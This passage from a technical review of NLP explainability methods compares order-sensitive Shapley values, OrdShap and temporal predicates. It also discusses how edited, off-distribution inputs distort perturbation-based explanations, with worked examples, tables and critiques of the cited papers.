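The inverted sentences improved accuracy without increasing the order total. Lu and Datta suspected that the model had learned to count shared words as evidence for "no", so they tested pairs of identical sentences, where the right answer is always "yes". The model got 36% of them wrong. This is better evidence than the correlations, since the scores led to a correct prediction about new inputs. Ordinary Shapley values did not reveal the problem, because they looked the same for both retrained models. Still, Lu and Datta go too far when they conclude that the original BERT uses only word occurrences,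 because its order total is more than half its occurrence total.

For sentiment, Lu and Datta examined sentences such as "The movie is not good". The order scores of "not" and "good" were close to zero for BERT and its smaller version, DistilBERT, but larger for RoBERTa and StructBERT. Lu and Datta then appended phrases such as "not gonna lie" to sentences without a negation, as in "The movie is good not gonna lie". On positive sentences, the accuracy of BERT and DistilBERT fell from 100% to 85%, while the other two models stayed at 100%.

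When Lu and Datta put a comma before the phrase, BERT's accuracy recovered to 99% and DistilBERT's to 96%. Moving the phrase to the start of the sentence also restored nearly all the accuracy. So the models used position, but they seem to have treated "good not" much like "not good". The relevant condition is that "not" and "good" are neighbours in either order. ReX can express this with two 2-D predicates, whereas low scores for order suggest only that the exact order matters little.

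A difference between the order scores from the two interventions can also reveal a fault in a model. In sentences like "The surgeons that admire the chef are short", a language model has to match "are" with "surgeons" rather than "chef". The subject's order score was higher under the absolute intervention than under the relative one, which suggested that the models relied on the subject being near the start. When Lu and Datta put a single symbol, such as a full stop, in front of each sentence, accuracy fell by 4 to 14 points across four models. It fell by at most 5 points on a similar kind of sentence where the two scores had been closer.

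These models are all several generations old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes. The experiments still show how to check a position score by working out an edit that should change the output and then trying it.

### A score for every element in every place

An order score from Lu and Datta's method measures how much it matters that an element is where it is. It doesn't show whether the output would rise if the element came earlier or later. Hill, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *OrdShap*, calculate this by moving each element through every place in the sequence. For element $i$ and place $\ell$, they take all the orderings $\sigma$ of the full sequence that put $i$ at $\ell$, and average the element's ordinary Shapley value over them:

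$$\gamma_{i,\ell}=\frac{1}{(n-1)!}\sum_{\sigma:\ i\text{ at }\ell}\phi_i(\sigma).$$

Here $\phi_i(\sigma)$ is the Shapley value of element $i$ in the reordered sequence, with masks replacing missing elements. The program shuffles the sequence before masking it. If it shuffled only the unmasked elements, an element that was the only one unmasked could never move, and the program would not treat all positions equally.

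A sentence of six words gives a matrix of 36 numbers. The entry for a word in its original place is not its importance in the original sentence, because the other words are still shuffled. Two summaries make the matrix easier to read. The value score is the average of an element's row, and the position score is the slope of a straight line through it:

$$\bar\gamma_i=\frac1n\sum_{\ell}\gamma_{i,\ell},\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)(\gamma_{i,\ell}-\bar\gamma_i)}{\sum_\ell(\ell-\bar\ell)^2}.$$

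The average place $\bar\ell$ is 3.5 for six words. A positive $\beta_i$ means the element adds more to the output when it comes later.

The value score has a basis in game theory. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes generalised games, in which a group's payoff depends on both its members and their order. Extending the Shapley value to such games requires a rule for where a new player joins the group. Nowak and Radzik always put the newcomer last, while Sánchez and Bergantiños average over every possible place. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) compares the two rules on a game where the payoff is 1 only if all the players stand in one particular order. With three players, Nowak and Radzik's rule gives 1/6 to the last player in that order and nothing to the others, while Sánchez and Bergantiños's rule gives each player 1/18.

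Hill and colleagues prove that their value scores are Sánchez-Bergantiños values. In the corresponding game, a group's payoff is the model's average output over all full orderings that keep the group's members in the given order. The scores also equal the ordinary Shapley values of the average output over all shuffles, so Kernel SHAP can estimate them. The proof doesn't extend to the position score, which is a fitted slope.

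The value scores therefore add up to the average output over all orders (minus the output when everything is masked), not to the output on the original input.

### Hats, a bag and gloves

Hill and colleagues illustrate the scores with a toy example in which someone draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag and nothing otherwise. A bag is worth nothing, and gloves count only in pairs. The sequence is hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove. Its total value is 0, because the hats come before the bag and the two right gloves don't make a pair. Ordinary Shapley values are zero for every item.

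The OrdShap matrix is easy to compute by hand. When a hat comes after the bag, the two are worth 3 together and nothing apart, so each gets 1.5. If a hat is at place $\ell$, the bag comes before it with probability $(\ell-1)/5$, so the hat gets $0.3(\ell-1)$. If the bag is at place $\ell$, each of the three hats follows it with probability $(6-\ell)/5$, so the bag gets $0.9(6-\ell)$.

| Item | Place 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Value score | Position score |
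|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hat | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.3 |
| Bag | 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | −0.9 |
| Each glove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hill and colleagues contradict themselves about the hats. They write that hats have "increased value in later positions", which is right, but then mention a "strongly negative coefficient" for them. That coefficient belongs to the bag, which is worth less the later it comes.

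The value scores add up to $3\times0.75+2.25=4.5$, the average value over all shuffles, although the sequence itself is worth 0. These scores are informative if the user wants to know what the items could contribute in a better order. They would mislead someone who expects them to account for the actual output, as ordinary Shapley values and Lu and Datta's scores do.

Another example from Hill and colleagues shows what the summaries lose. Their model adds up the values of ten tokens, one of which, B, is worth $0.1\ell^2$ at place $\ell$. If a masked token contributes zero, B's value score is 3.85 and its position score is 1.1. B's worth comes entirely from its place, but its value score is still high because it averages over the places. The position score is a slope, so it doesn't show that moving B from place 1 to place 2 adds only 0.3, while moving it from place 9 to place 10 adds 1.9.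 An element that matters only in the middle of a sequence would get a slope of zero. The full matrix shows such patterns, but estimating it takes a lot of computation.

### Two approximations

An exact calculation needs every subset and every ordering, which for ten elements is already over 3.7 billion combinations. Hill and colleagues propose two approximations. The first samples orderings and subsets separately for each element and estimates the whole matrix. Its number of model calls grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. The second fits all the value and position scores in one regression, so the number of model calls doesn't have to grow with length, but it doesn't produce the matrix. The table gives average seconds per explanation on one graphics processor:

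| Target model | Kernel SHAP | OrdShap, regression | OrdShap, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.68 | 27.33 | 1,369 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.17 | 5.49 | 566 |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.69 | 29.29 | 2,471 |
| eICU, death | 0.21 | 5.53 | 984 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 1.85 | 54.61 | 680 |

The regression takes 26 to 42 times as long as Kernel SHAP, which is tolerable for a single explanation. The full matrix takes 9 to 41 minutes.

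The regression's position scores are not exactly the slopes of the matrix, because it leaves out the samples with nothing masked. The difference is negligible in the hat example, where the regression's exact solution is 0.303 for a hat and −0.909 for the bag. In the constraint on the value scores, an implementation should subtract the output of the fully masked input, as Hill and colleagues do in their proof. Their main formula incorrectly adds it.

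### Hospital records and film reviews

The first four models in the table are small BERT classifiers that Hill and colleagues trained on MIMIC-III and eICU, two databases of intensive-care stays. The input is a sequence of up to 150 tokens for the tests, drugs and infusions a patient received. For MIMIC-III, these come from the first 12 hours. The models predict whether the patient will die, or whether the stay will last at least three days. The fifth is a DistilBERT model that classifies IMDB film reviews, with whole sentences as the elements.

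To test the position scores, Hill and colleagues moved elements with negative scores to the start of the sequence and elements with positive scores to the end. If the scores are right, this should raise the probability of the originally predicted class. They moved more and more elements and averaged the probability over the whole process, for 200 inputs per model:

| Target model | OrdShap position scores | Best of five other methods | Random scores |
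|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III, length of stay | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.752 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 0.808 | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| eICU, length of stay | 0.885 | 0.783 | 0.761 |
| eICU, death | 0.963 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 0.883 | 0.874 | 0.870 |

The other methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, do little better than random scores. This is expected, because their scores measure how much an element matters and were not designed to show which way to move it. Random scores are the fairer baseline, and OrdShap clearly beats them on the hospital models. The gain is largest for predicting deaths in eICU, where reordering the same events changes the predicted risk considerably.

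On IMDB, the model's output barely changed whichever sentences the program moved, so sentence order seems to matter little to this classifier. Pham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about words by shuffling film reviews. But the IMDB result covers only the order of whole sentences. Moving a sentence keeps a phrase like "not bad" intact, so the model could still depend heavily on word order within sentences.

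The evidence for the value scores is weaker. Hill and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring elements, shuffled them and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. OrdShap did best on all five models, but its lead was only 0.001 to 0.007, and the standard errors were at least 0.01. When they masked the highest-scoring elements instead, OrdShap did best on the four hospital models and Kernel SHAP did best on IMDB.

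Hill and colleagues also describe one patient for whom the model predicted a short stay. Kernel SHAP gave a high score to a routine bedside glucose test, while OrdShap attributed most of the test's importance to its position in the sequence. This shows why separating out the effect of position could be useful to a doctor. The direction of the effect is unclear, though. They write that a late test points to a longer stay, but also that the test's late position explains its high Kernel SHAP score, and positive scores here favour a short stay.

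Shuffling medical events one at a time can make little sense if several happened during the same visit. For such records, Hill and colleagues give the matrix one column per visit instead of one per position. A record of nine events in three visits then has three columns, and the order of events within a visit doesn't affect the scores.

### Was OrdShap the first?

Lu and Datta published separate scores for occurrence and order three years before Hill and colleagues published OrdShap, and applied them to single sentences as well as to whole data sets. OrdShap is therefore not the first method to separate the effect of an element's value from the effect of its position, although Hill and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, it is. They don't cite Lu and Datta's work. They name PoSHAP as the closest earlier method, and their experiments include no other method that scores order.

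OrdShap is new in showing how an element's importance varies with its position and in giving its position score a direction. Hill and colleagues were also apparently the first to use Sánchez-Bergantiños values to explain a model. Whether OrdShap finds position effects more reliably than the 2022 method is an open question. The synthetic duplicate tasks would suit a comparison because their right answers are known.

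### Position scores or temporal predicates

Position scores work best when an element's effect depends on whether it comes early or late, and much less well when the effect depends on where the element is relative to another. Suppose a model outputs 1 when "never" comes directly before "fails" and 0 otherwise, and we apply OrdShap to "He never fails in any exam". If "never" is in any of the first five places, the chance that "fails" comes next is 1/5, and the two words share the credit. The row for "never" is therefore 0.1 in places 1 to 5 and 0 in place 6, which gives a value score of about 0.083 and a position score of −0.014. For "fails" the scores are 0.083 and +0.014.

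A user can't tell from these numbers that the model depends entirely on two words being neighbours. The position scores are close to zero because "never" can stand almost anywhere as long as "fails" directly follows it. ReX can express the whole explanation with one 2-D predicate if its samples separate the two words often enough. Lu and Datta's result on neighbouring duplicates suggests that their relative intervention suits this case better than OrdShap. The intervention would still give each word a separate score, so in a sentence with two such pairs the user would have to guess which words belong together.

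The methods also alter inputs differently. Both kinds of position score replace missing elements and keep the sequence at its original length. OrdShap can explain inputs of any length, but each explanation describes the model only at the length of its input. Lu and Datta had to run a separate experiment to find out what happens when a sentence grows by one symbol. Liu and Zhang delete elements, so a ReX explanation covers shorter inputs too.

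| | Order-sensitive Shapley Values | OrdShap | ReX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for six words | 12 scores | 36 scores, or 12 in summary | Weights for up to 1,161 predicates, or one rule |
| Length of altered inputs | 6 | 6 | 0 to 6 |
| Can identify a pair of related words | No | No | Yes |
| Added cost in the published tests | About 7 times the model calls of ordinary Shapley values | 26 to 42 times the running time of Kernel SHAP | No extra model calls for LIME or Kernel SHAP, but a slower regression |

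On Lu and Datta's sequences of eight symbols, ordinary Shapley values needed about 330 model calls per input, and their own scores needed about 2,400, about seven times as many. They computed averages over many inputs, which converge faster than an explanation of a single input.

Position scores are easier to read than a long list of overlapping weights because each element has its own score and credit isn't split among near-duplicates. A short ReX anchor is even easier to read, and it specifies when it applies. The students in Liu and Zhang's study could use such rules to predict a model's output. Neither Lu and Datta nor Hill and colleagues tested their scores on people.

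OrdShap directly shows a doctor whether an early or a late test in a hospital record raised the predicted risk. For a phrase such as "never fails", a temporal predicate is better. If the model takes little compute to run, a user can first use position scores to find the elements whose place matters, then fit 2-D predicates only to pairs that include them. Using OrdShap's slopes for the first step is risky, because they would have ruled out both words in "never fails". Relative order scores would be a safer filter.

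## What goes wrong when edited sequences are unlike the training data

Temporal predicates and position scores both describe a target model using its outputs on edited sequences. These outputs show how the model processes real inputs only if it processes edited sequences the same way. It may not, because it was usually trained on complete sentences or plausible records, while deletion and swapping produce fragments and scrambled sequences. Researchers call such inputs off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

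### Fragments, scrambles and impossible records

Deletion and at most one swap can make 304 sequences from "He never fails in any exam", but only 21 of them are unbroken stretches of the original. A few of the others are good English, such as "He fails in any exam", but most are garbled, such as "exam never in He".

Deletion also shortens the input, and length alone can affect the output. If the short reviews in the training data were mostly positive, the model may have learned to associate short texts with praise. Every deletion would then raise the positive score a little, whichever word it removed.

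Editing a record of events can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose a hospital record lists ten events, from admission to discharge. Of the 45 possible swaps of two events, 17 move the admission or the discharge, so the patient might receive a drug before arriving or after leaving. Deleting readings from a heart trace can join the start of one beat to the end of another, creating a jump that no heart would produce.

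An explanation based on such samples can correctly describe the model's behavior on them and still mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentiment model gives "Bob is not a bad boy" a positive score of 0.9, but gives 0.4 to every version with a word missing because it reacts to broken text. Leave-one-out then gives each of the six words an importance of 0.5, so "a" looks as important as "not". People who submit only complete sentences will never see the model's reaction to broken text, and a fidelity test on more fragments wouldn't reveal the problem.

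How much this mismatch matters depends on how people use the model. A model that processes search queries or hurried notes often receives fragments. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of the film reviews in the ReX experiments, has labels for phrases as well as whole sentences, so a model trained on those phrases has many fragments in its training data, but not scrambled text.

### Questions reduced to one word

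*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) is an early demonstration of how strangely models can behave on fragments. Its method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word as long as the model's prediction stays the same. Feng and colleagues estimated importance from gradients and used beam search, which follows several candidates at once, to look for the shortest result.

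In one example, a model read a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction then shortened the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues applied the method to three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI), and answering questions about an image (VQA). They then asked crowd workers to do the same tasks with the original or the reduced text.

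| Task | Mean words left | Human score, original text | Human score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, "follows" | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, "neither" | | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, "contradicts" | | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |

The models answered all of these examples correctly before and after reduction, because Feng and colleagues selected correct predictions and the method preserves them. The workers' scores fell sharply except where the right answer was "neither", which is also a sensible guess when information is missing. When workers chose between a reduced text and one with the same number of words kept at random, they split almost evenly.

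In one of the reductions, a paragraph described where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practiced, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The method removed "Broncos" from the question first, which made it unanswerable, but the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues rightly attribute this failure to the model and not the importance score, since the low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the model did not rely on the word.

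Later removals are harder to justify. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after the method removed just one supposedly unimportant word. An explanation of the complete question would not have shown the user that this could happen.

Feng and colleagues attribute the results to overconfidence, because ordinary training does not teach a model to give uncertain outputs on nonsense. They therefore trained the models further to do so on reduced texts. Accuracy on normal examples stayed about the same. The mean reduced length rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD and by less than one word on the other two tasks.

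These models predate BERT, and input reduction searches for strange text that keeps the prediction. A random sampler would rarely produce "did". The experiment therefore shows that a model can be confident on nonsensical input, but not how often this confidence distorts an ordinary explanation.

### Accidents of training

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) explains more carefully why off-distribution inputs are a problem. The usual complaint, which the paper traces to Hooker and colleagues, is that when a model does worse after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the unfamiliar input was the cause.

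Hase and colleagues argue that, when explaining a single trained model, if a program edits the input and the output changes, the edit is clearly the cause. One can ask what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar, but making them familiar would require different training data and therefore produce a different model.

Hase and colleagues argue that someone who reads that "awful" was important assumes that the model learned from its training data to treat "awful" as evidence. The training data largely determine what the model does on familiar inputs, but its output on unfamiliar ones depends much more on incidental factors, such as the network's random starting values, the order of the training examples, or technical settings chosen by its developers. An explanation based on unfamiliar inputs therefore contains information that its readers don't expect and can't recognise.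 Hase and colleagues call such an explanation socially misaligned, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

Their example is a BERT model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the program replaces it with the mask token, so the score is

$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{mask}).$$

The mask never appears in the dictionary, so the model has learned nothing about its sentiment. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask 0.20 and the other gives it 0.90. The importance of "awful" is then 0.75 in one model and 0.05 in the other, although they agree on every word in the dictionary. (BERT did see masks during its earlier training on general text, but that training didn't involve sentiment labels.)

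How convincing the argument is depends on what the explanation is for. If a user only wants to predict one model's outputs on fragments, it doesn't matter whether those outputs come from learning or accident. The fidelity scores for ReX measure this kind of prediction. But most people want to know what the model has learned about words and their order, and for them the argument is convincing. It also suggests a test for anyone who can retrain the model several times. If the resulting models agree on real sentences but their explanations differ, the edited inputs are a likely cause.

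### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues next compared five replacement functions, the rules for handling a "removed" element. They trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times each on SNLI and on SST-2, the two-label version of the film reviews. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, the same tokens for every function, and measured accuracy.

| Replacement function | What happens to a removed token | Result |
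|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the model can't attend to it | One of the two best |
| Mask token | The mask token takes its place | One of the two best |
| Slice Out | It disappears and later tokens move forward | Up to 4.72 points below attention mask (RoBERTa, SST-2) |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the numbers that represent it | Up to 10.45 points below mask token (BERT, SST-2) |
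| Marginalize | A language model fills the gap in various ways, and the program averages the predictions | Regularly over 10 points below the best |

Slice Out is ordinary deletion, as in ReX and the default text explainer in the LIME package. If the model has had no special training, Hase and colleagues recommend hiding tokens from attention or masking them.

That advice is hard to follow with a model behind a web interface, which usually accepts only text. Many language models that generate text also have no mask token. A common compromise, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), is to insert a neutral token, which keeps the length stable. But this token can also make the sequence unlike the training data, and like any mask, it can't show the effect of shortening the sequence.

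### Training the model on fragments

The most direct remedy is to train the model on such fragments. Hase and colleagues do this in Counterfactual Training by adding a copy of every training example that keeps the original label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 points across six data sets.

For BERT on SNLI, it improved accuracy on inputs with removed tokens by as much as 22.9 points. The differences between replacement functions almost disappeared, so deletion became about as good as masking. The largest gap they report was 2.23 points, between attention masking and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed. They didn't include the compute-intensive Marginalize function in this part.

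The training also changed how good explanations appeared to be. One deletion test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the words that a random search found most important lowered confidence by 55.8 points in ordinary models but only 31.6 points in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make these scores easier to inflate, because a search can more readily find a set of words that pushes the model's confidence to an extreme.

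Counterfactual Training produces a new model, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain an existing one, because the two may behave differently. Someone using a model through a web interface also can't retrain it.

The training can also attach the wrong label to an input when the removed words carry meaning. "Bad boy" is a fragment of "Bob is not a bad boy", so the training would present it as positive. Masking at least lets the model detect that something is missing, whereas deletion leaves an ordinary phrase with the wrong label. Enough of these examples could weaken the model's response to negation.

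Extending the method to swaps would be worse. If "The film was bad, not good" appeared in training as a swapped copy of "The film was good, not bad" and kept the positive label, the model would learn to ignore word order. Swapped samples would then resemble the training data, but the model would have lost the sensitivity to word order that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Is accuracy a fair test?

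Hase and colleagues use a model's accuracy after words are removed to estimate how familiar the edited inputs are to it. Accuracy can also fall because the removed words carried information, so the researchers compare functions that remove the same words and attribute any difference in accuracy to unfamiliarity. This is reasonable only if every function leaves the same information behind.

Deletion removes more information than masking because it also erases the original positions of the remaining words and the gaps between them. Part of its 4.72-point disadvantage could therefore reflect lost information about order. Deletion performed nearly as well as masking once Counterfactual Training had made fragments familiar to the model, which suggests that this part is small. However, that result is for BERT on SNLI, while the 4.72-point gap is for RoBERTa on SST-2.

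Marginalize is a clearer problem for the measure. If the program removes "good" from "The film was good", a language model may fill the gap with "bad". Accuracy then falls because the new text contains false evidence, even though it reads naturally, so low accuracy here is a poor indicator of how familiar the text is.

Accuracy can also stay high on nonsensical inputs, as it did by design in input reduction. It is most convincing when used to compare ordinary and retrained models on the same fragments. Both receive the same information, so the retrained model's gain of 22.9 points means the ordinary model failed to use much of that information.

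Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that nobody generally knows what accuracy to expect on partly masked text. But when every token is masked, only the text's length remains, and a model should do at least as well as one that always predicts the most common label. RoBERTa models with ordinary training did worse, which is clear evidence of an off-distribution problem.

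For partly masked text, Madsen and colleagues use a statistical test called MaSF, which records the typical range of a model's internal values on validation data and calculates how unusual a new input's values are. They also train their models on masked text, building on an idea from Hase and colleagues. They leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, anywhere from none to all. This training didn't reduce performance on any of 16 data sets, and only models trained this way consistently passed the test on masked inputs.

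The MaSF test and accuracy sometimes disagree. On bAbI-2, a set of artificial reasoning problems, MaSF flagged fully masked inputs as unusual even after the new training, while accuracy looked normal. Madsen and colleagues suspect the test was wrong, because few of its reference examples were fully masked. Passing the test doesn't prove that inputs resemble the training data, because a statistical test can't show that there is no difference. MaSF also needs the model's internal values, so it can't check a model that is available only through its outputs.

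### Missingness bias

Image models have a similar problem. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for the distortion caused by painting over part of an image to "remove" it. When the researchers blacked out random squares of photographs, ResNet-50, a standard image network, increasingly predicted "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". It was evidently responding to the black squares rather than the rest of the picture.

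LIME's explanations were worse as a result. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with each of eight colors filling the removed regions, and its explanations for ResNet-50 agreed with one another barely more than random ones would. Removing the regions that LIME ranked highest changed the prediction about as fast as removing random regions.

Leaving out the unwanted patches largely avoided the problem in vision transformers, which read an image as a set of patches. The results for Slice Out show that removing words from a sentence is harder than Jain and colleagues suggest when they call it easy in comparison. Each patch carries a code for its position, so the remaining patches stay where they were. Leaving out a patch is therefore more like hiding a word from attention than deleting it and closing the gap.

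Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each label on altered and on intact inputs. If $p'_c$ and $p_c$ are the shares of label $c$ on altered and intact inputs, the bias is

$$\sum_c p'_c \ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}.$$

Suppose a sentiment model labels half of complete reviews positive, but only 20% of shortened ones. The bias is $0.2\ln 0.4 + 0.8\ln 1.6 \approx 0.19$, and it would be zero if the two shares were equal.

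The measure is easy to compute but crude. If deletion changes as many labels from positive to negative as from negative to positive, the share of each label stays the same and the bias is zero, however many predictions are wrong. A shift in the shares can also be correct, since a spam filter should label fewer messages as spam when the suspicious words are gone.

Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, which corrects a model's output without changing the model. It replaces the raw label scores $z$ with $Wz+b$, fitting $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected output on an altered input matches the model's own label for the intact one. Fitting takes seconds. They tested MCal on medical images, tables and exam questions, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer the questions. It often reduced the bias more than retraining the model did. Other ways of altering the input, which for text meant deleting words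 instead of inserting a dummy string, gave inconsistent results.

It is less clear how much the correction improves an explanation of text. If a model has two labels and a single score for how strongly it favours "positive", one correction for all samples can only multiply this score by a constant and add another. If LIME fits its weighted sum to the score, every word's weight changes by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each share of removed words, which can change the ranking. Even so, "not bad boy" and "Bob is a" would get the same correction, because both keep three of the six words.

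Their tests of LIME and SHAP explanations used brain scans. For text, they show one question where the correction increased the weight of "hematuria", a relevant symptom, in GPT-4o mini's explanation. However, they say medical experts would still need to check such changes. They also warn that someone can deliberately build a model to mislead perturbation explanations.

### Single deletions in recent language models

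Recent language models can handle much messier text than the models of 2018, but deleting a single token can still reverse their answers. Clarke, Karn and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) using CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. For each question, they ran GPT-5.2 on the original text and on every version with one token deleted, 100 times each.

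A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If it is right 70% of the time, two runs of an unchanged prompt will disagree in 42% of cases. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore compares many answers before an edit with many after it, and checks whether the difference exceeds the normal variation between runs.

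GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but its accuracy fell to about zero when Clarke and colleagues removed "hard" from "hard-working". A deletion-based explanation would rank "hard" among the most important tokens, although the word doesn't affect the logic of the question.

The odd leftover "-working" probably doesn't fully explain this result, because GPT-5.2 was just as erratic on normal text. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8% of the time with the text intact, and removing any of several tokens raised its accuracy to almost 100%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the model relied on superficial patterns in the questions, which it had probably learned from published CLadder data.

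This complicates Hase and colleagues' argument. A model's output is more likely to reflect what it learned when the input is familiar, but what it learned may be fragile and of little interest to a user. The deletion scores for "hard" may be accurate without usefully explaining how the model answers such questions.

The model apparently ran without extended reasoning in this test. It answered 74.9% of questions of this type correctly in that mode and 99.1% at a medium reasoning setting, so such reversals are probably much rarer when the model reasons at length.

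Removing important information often had less effect than removing "hard". Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the description of what causes what, both of which a formal solution needs, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. High accuracy after a deletion can therefore mean the model has a shortcut, which is another reason not to treat accuracy as a measure of familiarity. The deletions were also useful here because they exposed the shortcut.

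### Do explanations survive small edits?

Users also need to know whether a minor edit to the text changes an explanation. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used leave-one-out deletion to explain texts from three data sets before and after various edits, and recorded how often the top-ranked word changed. The study covered 64,800 cases and six models: BERT, RoBERTa, and four Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

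| Edit | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting random words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
| Shuffling words locally | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Replacing words with synonyms, or translating to German and back | about 3% | about 2% |
| Average over all edits | 47.0% | 12.5% |

Llama 70B had the lowest average, 8.3%. The two groups still differed when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. In a small comparison on BERT, LIME was even less stable than leave-one-out. The top word changed in 74.4% of cases with LIME and 58.9% with leave-one-out.

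These figures may be misleading evidence that large language models have mostly solved the problem, because the formula in the paper compares the position of the top word in the two texts, not the word itself. If the program does the same, deleting an earlier word counts as a change even when the explanation picks the same word again. Suppose a text has 20 different words, the top word is equally likely to be anywhere, and the edit deletes two words at random. The top word then keeps its position only 30% of the time, so a perfectly stable explanation would appear to change in 70% of cases.

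This could account for much of the instability of BERT and RoBERTa under deletion and shuffling. It would also make the 19.8% for the larger models suspiciously low, unless their top word was usually near the start of the text. The rule for ties could produce that result, because Zhang and colleagues choose the leftmost word when several are equally important. If a large model is so confident that removing any one word leaves its probability at practically 100%, all the words tie at zero and the first word is selected both before and after the edit, which would make an uninformative explanation look stable.

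The low figure for translation is puzzling too, since translating a text to German and back usually changes some words and moves others. Perhaps many of the texts came back unchanged. A repeat of the study could settle these doubts by matching words across the two versions, reporting how often they tied, and separately analyzing cases where the edit removed the top word, because even a good explanation has to change in those cases.

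## Making edited sequences realistic

Hase and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model on fragments, which doesn't help anyone who has to explain a model as it is. The alternative is to keep the model unchanged and produce more realistic samples. For text, this usually means replacing the removed words with plausible ones written by a language model. Most of these techniques limit how far a sample's length and order can change, but a program can't fit temporal predicates without those changes.

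### Replacing a word with a likely one

If a sentiment model labels all broken text negative, deletion makes every word of a positive review look important and no word of a negative one. For this reason, Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue for testing language models only on text that could plausibly occur. Their method, OLM, replaces a word with others that fit the context and measures how far the output falls on average:

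$$r(x_i)=f(x)-\sum_{w}p_{LM}(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{\setminus i},w).$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the sentence with a gap at position $i$, $p_{LM}(w\mid x_{\setminus i})$ is the probability that a language model puts the word $w$ in the gap, and $f$ is the target model's probability for the class. In practice, the program draws 100 words from BERT for each gap and averages the target model's outputs.

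*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) includes the sentence "good film, but very glum", which a RoBERTa model labels positive with a probability of 0.98. BERT drew 100 words for each gap, and Harbecke lists every word drawn at least twice. The averages and scores below are calculated from the listed words, which cover between 55 and 100 of the draws for each gap.

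| Original | Most frequent replacements | Average output | OLM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good (34), nice (10) | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| film | looking (11), news (5) | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| glum | bad (26), short (11) | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| full stop | full stop (100) | 0.98 | 0 |

Deletion gives very different scores, with 0.98 for "good" and almost zero for the other words. Surprisingly, OLM counts "glum" as strong evidence for a positive label. This is because OLM compares a word with its likely alternatives, and BERT often replaces "glum" with "bad", which is harsher. The model assigns "good film, but very bad" a probability close to 1 of being negative.

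The high score for "film" seems to come from unsuitable replacements. BERT also proposed "idea", "plan" and "morning", which fit the grammar but not a film review, and the model labelled most of the versions with these words negative.

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, published nearly the same idea in the same year. They take the average over BERT's whole vocabulary instead of a sample, and compare odds instead of probabilities:

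$$\log_2\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}-\log_2\frac{m}{1-m},\qquad m=\sum_{w}p_{LM}(w\mid x_{\setminus i})\,f(x_{\setminus i},w).$$

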